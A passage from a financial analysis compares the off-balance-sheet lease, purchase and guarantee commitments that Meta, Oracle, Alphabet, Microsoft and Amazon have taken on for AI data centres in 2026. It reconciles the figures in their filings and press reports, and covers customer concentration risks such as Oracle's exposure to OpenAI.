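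These positions are compatible, because Meta might be unsure about renewing and still expect the campus to keep its value, in which case it could leave without paying. But Meta would then be relying on a fairly optimistic view of what a vast, specialised building in Louisiana would be worth to someone else. If demand for AI computing collapsed, Meta would have more reason to leave, and the campus would probably lose value at the same time.

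If Meta consolidated the Hyperion venture, putting all of the venture's debt on its own balance sheet, its reported borrowings would eventually rise from $58.7 billion to about $86 billion. Its off-balance-sheet commitments would fall by $12.31 billion because the lease would no longer appear in the footnotes, and Nikkei's total would be slightly lower as a result.

Meta may form more ventures like Hyperion. In March 2026 it approved a plan to dispose of data-centre land and unfinished buildings it valued at $1.48 billion. It expected to contribute them to a third party within a year to develop data centres jointly.

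### Oracle's $273 billion, nearly all of it rent

Oracle's commitments grew more than 30-fold in four years, to $273.3 billion on 31 May 2026, the end of its financial year, so they must have been below about $9.1 billion in fiscal 2022. That was at most 4% of the five companies' commitments at the time, compared with 17% of the July total.

Leung's and Lebowitz's figures leave about $443 billion of leases and $251 billion of purchase commitments for Meta and Oracle together. Subtracting the amounts in Meta's filing leaves Oracle with about $260 billion of leases and $13 billion of purchase commitments.

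Oracle's capital spending was $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026, and it expects $90 billion to $95 billion in fiscal 2027, so it must plan to buy far more equipment than the small amount it had listed as purchase commitments in May. The July total captures Oracle's long-term rent quite well, but not the chips it will need for the buildings.

Oracle's uncommenced leases had reached $288 billion by 31 August, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). That is about 11% more than the $260 billion estimated for May. Oracle probably signed more than $28 billion of new leases in those three months, because leases drop out of the footnote once landlords hand over the buildings.

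Oracle's remaining leases will also move from the footnote to the balance sheet sooner than Meta's. Sean reports that they start between the second quarter of fiscal 2027, which began in September 2026, and fiscal 2029, which ends in May 2029. If they were all like the 15-year lease discounted earlier at 6%, the $288 billion would become about $187 billion of liabilities within three years, compared with Oracle's borrowings of $129.5 billion at the end of May.

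### The Stargate chain

Much of this space is for AI companies, above all OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Oracle and OpenAI are partners in Stargate, a programme to build very large data centres in the United States. Usually, a developer finances and builds the buildings, and Oracle leases them. Oracle then installs servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, and sells the computing capacity to OpenAI. OpenAI pays Oracle from its revenue and the money it raises from investors.

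If the developer is late, Oracle does not owe rent yet, but it cannot sell the capacity yet either. If OpenAI cannot pay after handover, Oracle still owes the rent and has to find another customer for the capacity.

Construction has sped up. In June The Next Web reported that Oracle had delivered 42% of the capacity at Abilene, Texas, the main Stargate site. By September Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 75% of capacity, according to Wallstreetcn's account of Oracle's call with analysts. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model there. Across all its sites, Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of AI computing capacity, with more than 300,000 GPUs, in the quarter to August. That was almost three times as much as in the previous quarter.

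Analysts on the call asked about possible delays at two other sites, in New Mexico and Wisconsin. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said construction was going well at both and neither would affect the company's forecasts for fiscal 2027. But Oracle was still seeking an air permit for the New Mexico site and still working with the electricity regulator on a grid supply in Wisconsin. His assurance covers only the year to May 2027, while the leases start as late as fiscal 2029.

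### Leases that outlast customers

Oracle warns of the main risk in this business in its annual report, which says the terms of data-centre leases "typically do not align with the duration and pricing of customer contracts" (quoted by capefearadvisors in *Oracle, Adding It Up*).

Suppose Oracle rents a building for 15 years at $1 billion a year and sells its capacity to one customer for five years. When the customer's contract ends, Oracle still owes $10 billion of rent over the next ten years. It must persuade the customer to renew or find others, and its chips will be five years old. If the market price of computing has fallen, Oracle will earn less from the building while paying the same rent.

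Oracle's backlog suggests that its customer contracts are shorter than a typical data-centre lease. The backlog was $638 billion at the end of May and grew by $26 billion over the next three months. Wallstreetcn reports that Oracle expects about half of it to become revenue within 36 months. The backlog is more than twice as large as the lease commitments, but this comparison makes Oracle's position look stronger than it is. The same revenue also has to pay for chips, electricity, staff and interest, and much of it will arrive before most of the rent is due.

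On the September call, Magouyrk offered evidence that customers will renew. All the GPU contracts that expired in the quarter were renewed or resold at prices 20% above the original ones, although most of the chips were at least four years old. Customers were using 97.9% of Oracle's GPUs. This is good evidence that old chips don't quickly become worthless. It is weaker evidence that Oracle could find new users for whole campuses in the 2030s if its largest customer left, because those GPUs came from a much smaller business and Oracle was reselling them in a shortage.

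Some customers reduce Oracle's risk by paying in advance or supplying their own chips. capefearadvisors notes that Oracle described $75 billion of its backlog as "prepaid and customer supplied". Oracle added more than $30 billion of AI contracts in the quarter to August, and Magouyrk said these would need no extra money from the company. Such terms protect Oracle from buying hardware that nobody wants, but they do not shorten its leases, so it would still owe rent on an empty building if a customer took its chips away.

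### How much depends on OpenAI

Oracle does not disclose how much of its backlog comes from OpenAI. News reports have widely put it at about $300 billion, which would be 47% of the backlog in May. capefearadvisors searched Oracle's filings and both companies' public statements and found neither this figure nor any other breakdown of the backlog by customer. Oracle's executives added no detail when analysts asked.

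In a June 2025 filing, Oracle said it had signed a cloud contract that would bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, but it did not name the customer. That is nearly half of Oracle's fiscal 2026 revenue of $67.4 billion. In its latest annual report, Oracle attributes a $500 billion rise in its backlog to "certain significant cloud contracts" and warns that some of its cloud services depend more heavily on a number of large customers.

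Disclosure rules make this dependence hard to measure. A company must report any customer that accounts for at least 10% of its revenue, and Oracle had none in fiscal 2024, 2025 or 2026. But the rule counts only revenue already earned, so Oracle does not have to report a customer that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars and paid little so far. OpenAI may well cross the threshold as it uses more of the capacity at Abilene and elsewhere, though by then Oracle will have taken on many of the leases.

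Auditors have also treated this kind of business differently. Ernst & Young, which audits both Oracle and Meta, named only uncertain tax positions as a critical audit matter at Oracle. At CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI computing, Deloitte flagged the computing contracts, including whether they were leases or services. capefearadvisors draws no conclusion about which auditor was right, and the companies' contracts may differ.

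Oracle already relies on customers paying before it delivers what they have bought. In the quarter to August its capital spending was $28.5 billion, and its operations brought in about $23.1 billion. EconoTimes reports that $11.4 billion of the operating cash, almost half, came from customer prepayments. Without them, operating cash flow would have covered about two-fifths of capital spending. In fiscal 2026 Oracle also began to report some prepayments as partly borrowing, because customers had paid so far in advance. It received $4.6 billion of these, after reporting none in the previous two years, and recognises interest expense on them.

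## Alphabet: what its filings show

Most of the off-balance-sheet commitments of Alphabet, Google's parent company, are agreements to buy things, chiefly computing equipment and the capacity to make it, whereas Oracle's are mostly leases. By March 2026 Alphabet's commitments were nearly twice the roughly $206 billion that all five companies together had in fiscal 2022. By the end of September 2026 they had reached $1.05 trillion, 88% of it for purchases.

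| Date | Uncommenced leases | Purchase and other commitments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | $75.6 billion | $332.4 billion | $408.0 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $85.2 billion | $811.0 billion | $896.2 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $130.5 billion | $924.4 billion | $1,054.9 billion |

The March figures come from Lebowitz, the June figures from Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for that quarter, and the September figures from Sean's account of the next filing. The June total excludes a short-term lease of about $5.8 billion, which Alphabet disclosed separately.

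Lebowitz's March total fits two later reports. Alphabet's June filing raised Leung's five-company total by about $490 billion, close to the $488 billion difference between Alphabet's first two totals in the table. The Next Web's *Alphabet locked in $811 billion of future spending on AI infrastructure* (2026) put the rise in purchase commitments alone at nearly $500 billion, compared with $479 billion based on Lebowitz's figure.

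In March, Alphabet's commitments were 1.8 times its total liabilities, which were $225.2 billion according to its filing for that quarter. Three months later, its commitments were 3.2 times its liabilities, even though its liabilities had grown to $281.5 billion.

*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) gives a higher total of $1.08 trillion for September. The difference is probably rent on leases that have already begun, which came to $24.3 billion in June. Alphabet records those leases as liabilities.

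### What the supply agreements buy

Between March and June, Alphabet added more purchase commitments than it had accumulated in all the years before. Most of the June total came from long-term supply agreements, which reserve suppliers' future production capacity. Alphabet wants that capacity for its own technical infrastructure (mainly servers, network equipment and data centres) and for inventory, meaning hardware it will sell.

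Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $10.0 billion in the first half of 2026. It includes systems built around tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs. Google long kept these chips for its own data centres and cloud customers, but now also sells complete TPU systems to other companies. Some of what Alphabet has agreed to buy will therefore pass to customers within months of delivery, and Alphabet will count the cost against the revenue from the sale. According to The Next Web, the commitments include supply agreements for the TPUs that Google develops with the chip company Broadcom.

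The rest is for energy, content and ordinary purchase orders. In *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its end-2025 accounts, Alphabet put its content licences at $7.7 billion, which would be about 1% of the June total.

In June, Alphabet expected to complete most of its supply agreements by 2030. By September, Sean reports, the agreements ran until 2032, and Alphabet expected to make the significant majority of the payments by 2031. Its energy contracts last up to 26 years, with obligations until 2054. They generally have take-or-pay minimums and substantial termination fees.

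In June, Alphabet had $200.7 billion of purchase commitments due within 12 months. By September it had $213.4 billion, slightly more than the $195 billion to $205 billion it planned in July to spend on capex in 2026. The amount due within 12 months rose by $12.7 billion between those dates, while total commitments rose by $113.4 billion, so almost 90% of the increase was in commitments due more than a year later. At Meta, by contrast, payments due in 2027 grew faster than the total.

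Alphabet has therefore accepted a long period of risk in return for reserved production capacity. If AI chips stay scarce, that capacity will be valuable, and Alphabet can use the chips itself or sell them. If demand falls, it will have to keep buying equipment that it may not need and that will lose value faster than a building. Alphabet warned in the *Risk Factors* section of its annual report for 2025 that its "large, long-duration commercial agreements" could add to its liabilities if it, its counterparties or its vendors fail to meet their obligations.

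### Two totals and a change of method

Alphabet publishes two figures for purchase commitments. The figure in the notes to its accounts, $802.1 billion in September, covers only contracts with more than a year left to run. The wider figure in its discussion of cash needs was $924.4 billion. Sean explains that the $122.3 billion difference is mainly open purchase orders, which Alphabet has placed but suppliers have not yet filled. In June the two figures were $707.0 billion and $811.0 billion, a difference of $104.0 billion.

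The narrower figure includes commitments due within a year as well as longer-term ones. Alphabet owes $213.4 billion within a year, and even if that includes the whole $122.3 billion of open orders and other items, the remaining $91 billion or so must come from multi-year contracts. The narrower figure also includes $4.5 billion of standby letters of credit, which, like Meta's escrow, give suppliers some security, because a bank pays them if Alphabet does not.

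A contract does not always fix the price or the quantity. In September, according to Sean, Alphabet counted such contracts at their maximum contractual limits. Suppose a company agrees to buy between 1 million and 1.5 million chips, at a price between $10,000 and $12,000 each:

minimum = 1 million × $10,000 = $10 billion

maximum = 1.5 million × $12,000 = $18 billion

Meta counts minimums, so it would disclose $10 billion for this contract, while Alphabet would disclose $18 billion. The buyer would have to pay the first $10 billion regardless, but the other $8 billion would depend on later orders and prices. Alphabet's figure is therefore closer to the most it could owe, and Meta's is closer to the least. Converting one company's figure to the other's method would require the minimum and maximum for every variable contract.

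The counting method also affects the reported growth in Alphabet's commitments. Alphabet said in its June filing that it did not estimate variable obligations beyond "any minimum quantities and/or pricing". If it had switched to maximums by September, some of the $95.1 billion rise in its multi-year commitments came from the new method. The effect could be larger than $95.1 billion, because deliveries during the quarter would have reduced the total. But the change cannot explain the much bigger jump between March and June, since Alphabet was still counting minimums at the end of June.

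### Guaranteeing other companies' rent

Alphabet has also promised to pay the rent on data centres that other companies lease if those companies default. Sean (2026) found in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* that these guarantees grew from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $48.0 billion on 30 September 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* that they were $6.5 billion a year earlier.

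The guarantees help Google sell TPUs. 张's *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元，用“财务兜底”换TPU芯片订单* describes the usual arrangement, drawing on reporting by the technology publication The Information. A developer, often a former cryptocurrency miner such as Hut 8 or TeraWulf, needs to borrow to build a data centre. Its tenant may be Fluidstack, a cloud start-up that lenders might not trust to pay rent for ten years or more. Alphabet guarantees the rent, so the developer can borrow more cheaply. Fluidstack fills the building with TPUs and rents the computing capacity to Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models.

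By early August, Alphabet had guaranteed leases for about ten projects with a combined capacity of 2.4 gigawatts. The buildings were unfinished, so the guarantees had not yet taken effect. They do not cover the chips inside, which have separate financing, often with a guarantee from Broadcom.

The guarantees last up to 15 years, and the maximum Alphabet could owe falls as tenants pay their rent. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet can take over the lease and use the data centre itself, or sublet it. It can also end some guarantees early by making a termination payment. It may then receive cash or shares from the other parties, but it does not deduct these from the maximum.

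Alphabet accounts for the guarantees as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether someone else pays a debt. It must record them at fair value, which it estimates from how likely a default is, when it would probably happen and how much Alphabet could recover. In June the liability was $815 million, less than 2% of the $43.8 billion maximum. Alphabet does not consolidate the data-centre entities it supports, saying that it does not direct the activities that most affect their performance. Meta makes a similar argument for Hyperion.

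The low fair value is reasonable if defaults are rare and unconnected. But several of these tenants may depend on the same few AI companies. If one of those companies stopped paying, Alphabet could face several claims at once, in a market with plenty of empty data centres. Its right to use the buildings would help only if it still needed more capacity.

According to 张, Google has calculated internally that future revenue from TPUs will far exceed the cost of the guarantees. That is probably true if the tenants succeed, but tenants who cannot pay for their buildings are unlikely to keep buying chips.

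Alphabet has promised further support that it has not yet made final, and it guarantees other companies' orders for power equipment:

| Type of support | 30 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed guarantees on data-centre leases | $43.8 billion | $48.0 billion |
| Future guarantees, terms not yet final | $24.1 billion | $27.7 billion |
| Other guarantees, mainly for power equipment | $7.6 billion | $22.8 billion |
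| Total | $75.5 billion | $98.5 billion |

About two-thirds of the $23 billion increase came from the last type. These guarantees help energy companies order equipment with long delivery times, which they will use to supply Alphabet with power. If Alphabet has to pay, it may receive some of the equipment. *Alphabet股價曾瀉逾13% AI風險敞口遠超1萬億美元*, a report in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞, adds that Alphabet may in some circumstances have to buy AI chip systems back from customers. Such a promise would make the systems easier to sell, but customers would be most likely to use it when the chips had lost their value.

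This $98.5 billion should not be counted in the $1.05 trillion of commitments, because Alphabet may never have to pay anything under the guarantees, whereas it must pay for what it has agreed to buy if the suppliers deliver.

### The Blackstone venture

Of the $27.7 billion of guarantees still awaiting final terms, $10.0 billion is for Crux AI, a computing venture that Alphabet formed with the investment firm Blackstone. Alphabet owns a minority stake in Crux. Rijo found that Crux has also signed a $16.8 billion contract with Alphabet, which Alphabet includes in its backlog of future revenue.

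Alphabet therefore owns part of Crux, supplies it, and is a prospective guarantor of some of its obligations. If Crux attracts enough customers, Alphabet gains from both the contract and its stake. Otherwise, Alphabet's stake could lose value, and the company could lose some of the expected revenue and have to make payments under the guarantees. The $16.8 billion is about 3% of Alphabet's backlog, so Crux alone could not reduce the backlog much.

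### Money promised to Anthropic

Alphabet has a similar but much larger relationship with Anthropic. *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Alphabet had invested $13.3 billion in the company by July 2026 and promised up to $30 billion more. Anthropic in turn agreed to rent computing capacity from Google Cloud that will need at least five gigawatts of power, about the output of five nuclear reactors.

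Alphabet's June filing probably includes part of this promise, though Alphabet does not name the recipient. It had agreed to provide up to $20.0 billion to a private company by 2030, as loans or in return for shares. Each stage of the payment depends on the company meeting operational and financial targets. If the company is Anthropic, Alphabet may already have paid $10 billion of the $30 billion. Alphabet spent $21.1 billion on stakes in private companies and similar investments in the June quarter, up from $0.9 billion in the quarter before.

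Alphabet accounts for the $20.0 billion promise as an equity derivative. Lebowitz very likely meant this promise when he said that Alphabet's $408 billion included roughly $30 billion in "equity-derivative structures". The amount matches the sum Roytburg reports, but Lebowitz was probably wrong to include it in the $408 billion. In June, Alphabet reported the investment promise in addition to its $811.0 billion of purchase and other commitments.

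The size of the jump is also slight evidence against Lebowitz's view. Without the $30 billion, Alphabet's purchase commitments would have been about $302 billion in March and risen by $509 billion the next quarter. The Next Web's "nearly $500 billion" fits better with a rise of $479 billion, which assumes that the whole $332.4 billion was for purchases and similar contracts. This evidence is indirect, and Alphabet may have arranged its March figures differently. Even if Lebowitz is right, the investment promise would be less than 2% of the July total.

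The arrangement is an example of the circular demand that Nikkei warned about. Roytburg also points out that when Anthropic's valuation rises, Alphabet records the increase as profit. Alphabet reported $99 billion of gains on its shareholdings in the June quarter, mostly from Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX.

If Anthropic ran into trouble, Alphabet would probably not have to invest the remaining money, because Anthropic would miss its targets. But Alphabet's guarantees on data centres that serve Anthropic would become more likely to cost it money, just as its cloud business lost revenue and its shares in Anthropic lost value. The supply agreements would not change, and Alphabet would still have to buy the equipment it had ordered to meet Anthropic's demand.

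## Microsoft and Amazon: what their filings show

Nikkei's July figure for Microsoft, $338.7 billion, was partly out of date because more than two-fifths of it dated from June 2025. Its figure for Amazon, $210.1 billion, was roughly equal to the commitments of all five companies combined in fiscal 2022, but it may have been incomplete because it appears to leave out most contracts for buildings and equipment. Microsoft's commitments had reached $557.7 billion by June 2026, and Amazon's had reached $419.3 billion by September.

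### Two dates in one Microsoft figure

Microsoft's financial year ends on 30 June, so its fiscal 2027 began in July 2026. Nikkei Asia's July total includes $196.6 billion of Microsoft leases, which the company disclosed in its quarterly report for March 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). It also includes $142.1 billion of construction and purchase commitments, but that figure is older and comes from Microsoft's latest annual report, for the year to June 2025.

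| Date | Uncommenced leases | Construction and purchase commitments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | $92.7 billion | $142.1 billion | $234.8 billion |
| July total (mixed dates) | $196.6 billion | $142.1 billion | $338.7 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $329.1 billion | $228.6 billion | $557.7 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | about $365 billion | not published | unknown |

The $338.7 billion total adds Microsoft's construction and purchase commitments from June 2025 to its uncommenced leases from March 2026, so Microsoft never had this combination of commitments at one time. In June 2025, it had $142.1 billion of construction and purchase commitments but only $92.7 billion of uncommenced leases, according to Microsoft (2025). By March 2026, the leases had more than doubled, and its purchase commitments had almost certainly grown as well.

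Microsoft's later annual report shows that its construction and purchase commitments rose by $86.5 billion in the year to June 2026. If they rose by the same amount each month, they were about $207 billion in March, and Microsoft's total was about $404 billion. Nikkei's July total for the five companies would then have been $65 billion, or 4%, higher, and their commitments would have grown 8.3 times since fiscal 2022 instead of eight. By this rough estimate, the mixed dates made Microsoft's figure considerably too low but hardly affected Nikkei's main finding.

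Nikkei could have avoided the problem only by waiting, because Microsoft's auditor did not sign off on the new accounts until 29 July, eight days after the article appeared.

### The June 2026 annual report

In that report, Microsoft (2026) disclosed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, $34.6 billion of construction commitments and $194.1 billion of other purchase commitments. The total was $219 billion, or 65%, higher than the July figure. Leases added over three months accounted for $132.5 billion of the difference, and a year's growth in construction and other purchase commitments accounted for the remaining $86.5 billion.

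The purchase commitments are mainly for data centres and include take-or-pay contracts and open purchase orders. Microsoft expects to pay $169.0 billion of the $194.1 billion, or 87%, by June 2027. Only a quarter of Alphabet's purchase commitments in June were due within 12 months, because it had reserved suppliers' capacity for years ahead. Microsoft may therefore have less protection if chips become scarcer, but it is less exposed if demand falls after 2027.

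Sean found a warning in Microsoft's September filing that the company may have to sign long-term purchase commitments to obtain scarce supplies. Microsoft's spending on "other investing" also rose by $22.2 billion in fiscal 2026, mainly to help with the purchase of components. Money it has already paid out does not count as a commitment.

Meta and Alphabet report significant financing arrangements with outside entities. Microsoft says it has no arrangements with unconsolidated entities that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its liquidity or access to capital. This doesn't rule out small arrangements, or landlords that borrow against Microsoft's promised rent. But it suggests that Microsoft has no equivalent of Meta's guarantee on the Hyperion campus, and that its lease and purchase commitments account for most of what it has promised.

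### Microsoft's uncommenced leases

Microsoft signed leases much faster than landlords handed over buildings. Its uncommenced leases grew by $236.4 billion in fiscal 2026, while the leases that began that year added only $29.2 billion of right-of-use assets to its balance sheet. This gap arose even though construction was busy. Microsoft said on its July earnings call it had added 88 data centres during the year, 31 of them in the final quarter.

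Microsoft signed its leases in bursts. *Microsoft and Meta Commit to $50bn in New Data Center Leases* (Oladimeji, 2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis that found Microsoft added about $50 billion of leases in the quarter it reported in January. The net increase between March and June was more than two and a half times as large.

Growth in Microsoft's uncommenced leases then slowed. Sean calculated that the five companies had about $1,304 billion of uncommenced leases in their latest filings as of late November. Subtracting the amounts for Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle leaves about $365 billion for Microsoft in September, up 11% in three months after rising 67% in the previous three.

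Microsoft's upcoming leases now extend further into the future. In March, the company expected them to start between fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2031, and in June, between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033. By September, the latest start date was fiscal 2034, which ends in June 2034. The lease terms in June ranged from one to 20 years, so Microsoft could still be paying rent on some of these buildings in the 2050s.

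Some of the leases may never take effect. The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026) notes that, according to the annual report, some arrangements depend on "certain contractual conditions being met". Microsoft does not name the conditions, which might concern permits or a grid connection, for example, or say how much of the $329.1 billion depends on them. It attached no such qualification to its March figure, so part of the increase between March and June could be leases that are less firm than the earlier ones.

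Only 6% of the rent on Microsoft's leases that had not begun by June is due in fiscal 2027, based on two disclosures in its annual report. The table of contractual obligations shows that Microsoft expects to pay $32.4 billion that year on all its leases, including those that have not begun. Leases that have begun account for $13.2 billion of this, so the remaining $19.2 billion, more than half, must be for leases that had not begun by June.

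Microsoft will add these leases to its balance sheet as they begin. It owes $89.7 billion in payments on its existing finance leases and, after discounting, records a liability of $66.6 billion, or 74% of that total. At the same ratio, the $329.1 billion in payments on the new leases would become a liability of about $244 billion, nearly three times all the lease liabilities Microsoft recorded in June. The amount may be lower, because the existing finance leases have 13 years left on average and many of the new ones probably run longer, so their payments would be discounted more.

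### A change in how Microsoft classifies leases

US accounting rules distinguish finance leases from operating leases. A finance lease resembles a purchase, often because it covers most of the asset's useful life, while an operating lease is closer to ordinary rent. Microsoft counts new finance leases as capital spending, but not operating leases.

From July 2026, Microsoft assumes that its data centres will last 25 years instead of 15, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, said that more of its future data-centre leases would therefore be operating leases. A 15-year lease on a new building used to cover the building's whole assumed life but now covers 60% of it, below the 75% that companies commonly treat as the threshold for a finance lease. A lease can also qualify as a finance lease on other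 grounds, such as the value of its payments compared with the price of the building.

The tenant records a liability when either kind of lease commences, and Microsoft's figure for uncommenced leases includes both kinds. The change therefore doesn't affect the rent Microsoft owes or its off-balance-sheet commitments. But Microsoft will report lower capital spending for the same buildings, so its commitments will look larger relative to that spending.

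### Leases, customers and rented computing

Microsoft faces some of the same risk as Oracle, because its leases can last much longer than its customers' contracts. Its backlog from business customers was $678 billion in June, with an average duration of about 2.3 years. Microsoft will have to renew or replace those contracts many times during a 20-year lease. It is better placed than Oracle to keep the buildings in use, because it can run its own software in them and serve a much broader group of customers.

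Microsoft also rents computing capacity from specialist AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Its table of obligations gives no separate amount for these contracts, which could be either leases or purchase commitments. A contract is a lease if it gives Microsoft control of particular servers. If the provider can decide which machines to use, Microsoft is buying a service, and the minimum payments are a purchase commitment. Microsoft says it leases servers and network equipment as well as buildings, which may explain why some of its leases that have not yet started will last only a year.

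This makes the label "data-centre leases" slightly misleading. A 20-year lease on a building commits Microsoft to a site, where it can replace the chips as they age, while a contract for another company's servers commits it to particular equipment for a shorter time. Microsoft's total does not separate the two.

### What the $502 billion figure measures

MBI Deep Dives gives Microsoft's total commitments as about $502 billion and calculates that 68% of them fall due after fiscal 2027. The percentage is right, but the $502 billion is only the part due after fiscal 2027. Microsoft's contractual obligations in June 2026 totaled $743.8 billion, including $501.9 billion due after that fiscal year.

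Neither figure measures off-balance-sheet commitments, because Microsoft's table also covers bonds and leases that have begun. The company puts all its leases on one line, but the payment schedule in its lease note makes it possible to separate them:

| Obligation on 30 June 2026 | Due in fiscal 2027 | Due later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds: principal | $9.3 billion | $36.9 billion | $46.1 billion |
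| Bonds: future interest | $1.4 billion | $24.1 billion | $25.6 billion |
| Leases that have begun | $13.2 billion | $101.2 billion | $114.4 billion |
| Uncommenced leases | $19.2 billion | $309.9 billion | $329.1 billion |
| Construction commitments | $29.8 billion | $4.7 billion | $34.6 billion |
| Other purchase commitments | $169.0 billion | $25.1 billion | $194.1 billion |
| Total | $241.9 billion | $501.9 billion | $743.8 billion |

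The first three rows come to $186.1 billion, a quarter of the total. They arise from bonds and leases already on the balance sheet, although Microsoft records the leases at a discount and records interest only as it accrues. The other three rows come to $557.7 billion, the amount that can be compared with Nikkei's figure.

Using $502 billion as Microsoft's off-balance-sheet total involves two errors that partly cancel out. The figure includes $162.2 billion of payments on existing bonds and leases, but leaves out the $218.1 billion of off-balance-sheet commitments due first, in fiscal 2027.

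No comparable total exists for September. Sean found that Microsoft's quarterly report gives no amount for purchase commitments. Repeating Nikkei's method today would mean adding September's leases to June's purchase commitments. The total would be about $594 billion and would again mix two dates, though they are only three months apart.

### Amazon's $210 billion

Amazon had the smallest share of the July total among the five companies, split almost evenly between leases that had not yet started and unconditional purchase obligations. The Real Investment Advice figures for March 2026 are consistent with Amazon's *Commitments and Contingencies* note for December 2025, which lists $96.4 billion of leases and $84.8 billion of purchases. By these figures, Amazon's total grew 16% in the first quarter of 2026.

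Amazon's latest filing makes the July figure look incomplete. According to Sean's account of the filing, on 30 September Amazon had $164.9 billion of leases that had not yet begun and $94.8 billion of unconditional commitments to buy energy, digital content and software. Amazon separately listed $159.6 billion of agreements to acquire property and equipment.

| Type of commitment | 31 December 2025 | 31 March 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
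|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommenced leases | $96.4 billion | $106.4 billion | $164.9 billion |
| Unconditional purchase obligations | $84.8 billion | $103.8 billion | $94.8 billion |
| Property and equipment agreements | no separate figure | no separate figure | $159.6 billion |
| Total | $181.1 billion | $210.1 billion | $419.3 billion |

Amazon's total doubled between March and September, mostly because of growth in the agreements for property and equipment. The two categories in the July figure together grew by 24%, as leases rose by 55% and the other purchase obligations fell by 9%.

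Amazon may have signed these agreements after March, in which case Nikkei missed nothing. Or many of them may have already existed without Amazon listing them. Amazon leaves out open orders that support normal operations and that it can generally cancel, so equipment orders may have become reportable only when it agreed to firmer terms. Amazon might also have counted some of the agreements as purchase obligations in March and moved them later, but this is unlikely to explain most of the $159.6 billion, because purchase obligations fell by only $9 billion.

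The answer affects Amazon's rank among the five companies. If Amazon had more than $63 billion of such agreements in March, its commitments were larger than Oracle's $273.3 billion. It would have needed about $129 billion to pass Nikkei's figure for Microsoft. Amazon had the smallest total of the commitments Nikkei counted, but its full commitments may not have been the smallest.

Even the new figure probably understates what Amazon will buy soon. It includes only $14.0 billion of property and equipment payments for the last three months of 2026. Amazon (2026) reports that its investing activities used $64.2 billion of cash in the March quarter. That sum includes other investments, but the gap is so wide that much of Amazon's equipment must come from orders it can cancel or has yet to place.

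Amazon's counting rules also make its total smaller than some other companies' methods would. Where prices or terms can vary, it counts only the minimum, as Meta does, whereas Alphabet has used maximum limits. Microsoft includes open purchase orders, while Amazon excludes those it can generally cancel, so Microsoft might disclose a server order that Amazon would leave out.

### When Amazon must pay

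Of the five companies, only Amazon still publishes a full schedule of its commitments for each of the next five years, as MBI Deep Dives points out. The table below combines figures from two dates. The schedule for leases and other purchases comes from the December note, and the schedule for property and equipment is the September one, as given by Sean.

| Payments due | Uncommenced leases (December 2025) | Unconditional purchases (December 2025) | Property and equipment (September 2026) |
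|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $5.8 billion | $19.9 billion | $14.0 billion (last quarter only) |
| 2027 | $9.1 billion | $8.9 billion | $63.9 billion |
| 2028 | $6.4 billion | $7.2 billion | $25.2 billion |
| 2029 | $6.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $25.4 billion |
| 2030 | $6.7 billion | $6.6 billion | $28.9 billion |
| After 2030 | $61.7 billion | $35.5 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Total | $96.4 billion | $84.8 billion | $159.6 billion |

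Almost two-thirds of the lease payments and 42% of the other purchases fall due after 2030. But Amazon must pay nearly half of the money committed under the property and equipment agreements by the end of 2027, and all but 1% by the end of 2030.

The $63.9 billion due in 2027 is seven times what Amazon had scheduled for that year, as of December, on leases that had not yet started. A study that counted those leases but not the equipment would therefore have left out most of the near-term pressure on Amazon's cash. It would still have included the longest obligations, which are harder to escape if demand changes.

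### Debt inside Amazon's $650 billion

MBI Deep Dives puts Amazon's total commitments in June 2026 at $650 billion. Like Microsoft's $743.8 billion, this figure covers every contractual obligation in the company's table, including money it has already borrowed.

In its December note, Amazon expected to pay $108.2 billion in principal and interest on its long-term debt, $121.8 billion on leases that had begun, and $9.6 billion on what it calls financing obligations. These came to $239.6 billion, compared with $181.1 billion for purchase obligations and leases that had not yet begun.

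Amazon then raised another $53.4 billion of long-term debt in the March quarter. Adding this to the December figure gives about $293 billion, before interest on the new debt. Therefore, probably no more than about $360 billion of the $650 billion was off the balance sheet in June. The amount could be considerably lower, because interest on long-term bonds adds up over the years and Amazon may have borrowed more in the June quarter.

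Almost 60% of Amazon's total obligations fall due after 2030, which MBI Deep Dives cites to argue that they are manageable. The argument is fair for the company's finances as a whole but weaker for its off-balance-sheet commitments. Debt helps to raise the share, since 68% of the debt payments outstanding as of December were due after 2030. If leases and other purchases kept their December timetable, only a little over a third of the $419.3 billion reported in September falls due after 2030. Newly signed leases probably start later than the old ones, which would raise that share somewhat.

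### How much each company rents

Neither company discloses what share of its data centres it owns, but several figures suggest that Microsoft relies more on renting than Amazon does.

Microsoft owned 58 million square feet of property in June 2026 and leased 54 million. These figures include offices. Without its headquarters near Seattle, Microsoft owned 46 million square feet and leased 52 million. Outside the United States, it leased almost twice as much as it owned. Floor area is only a rough guide, because a square foot of data centre costs far more than a square foot of office.

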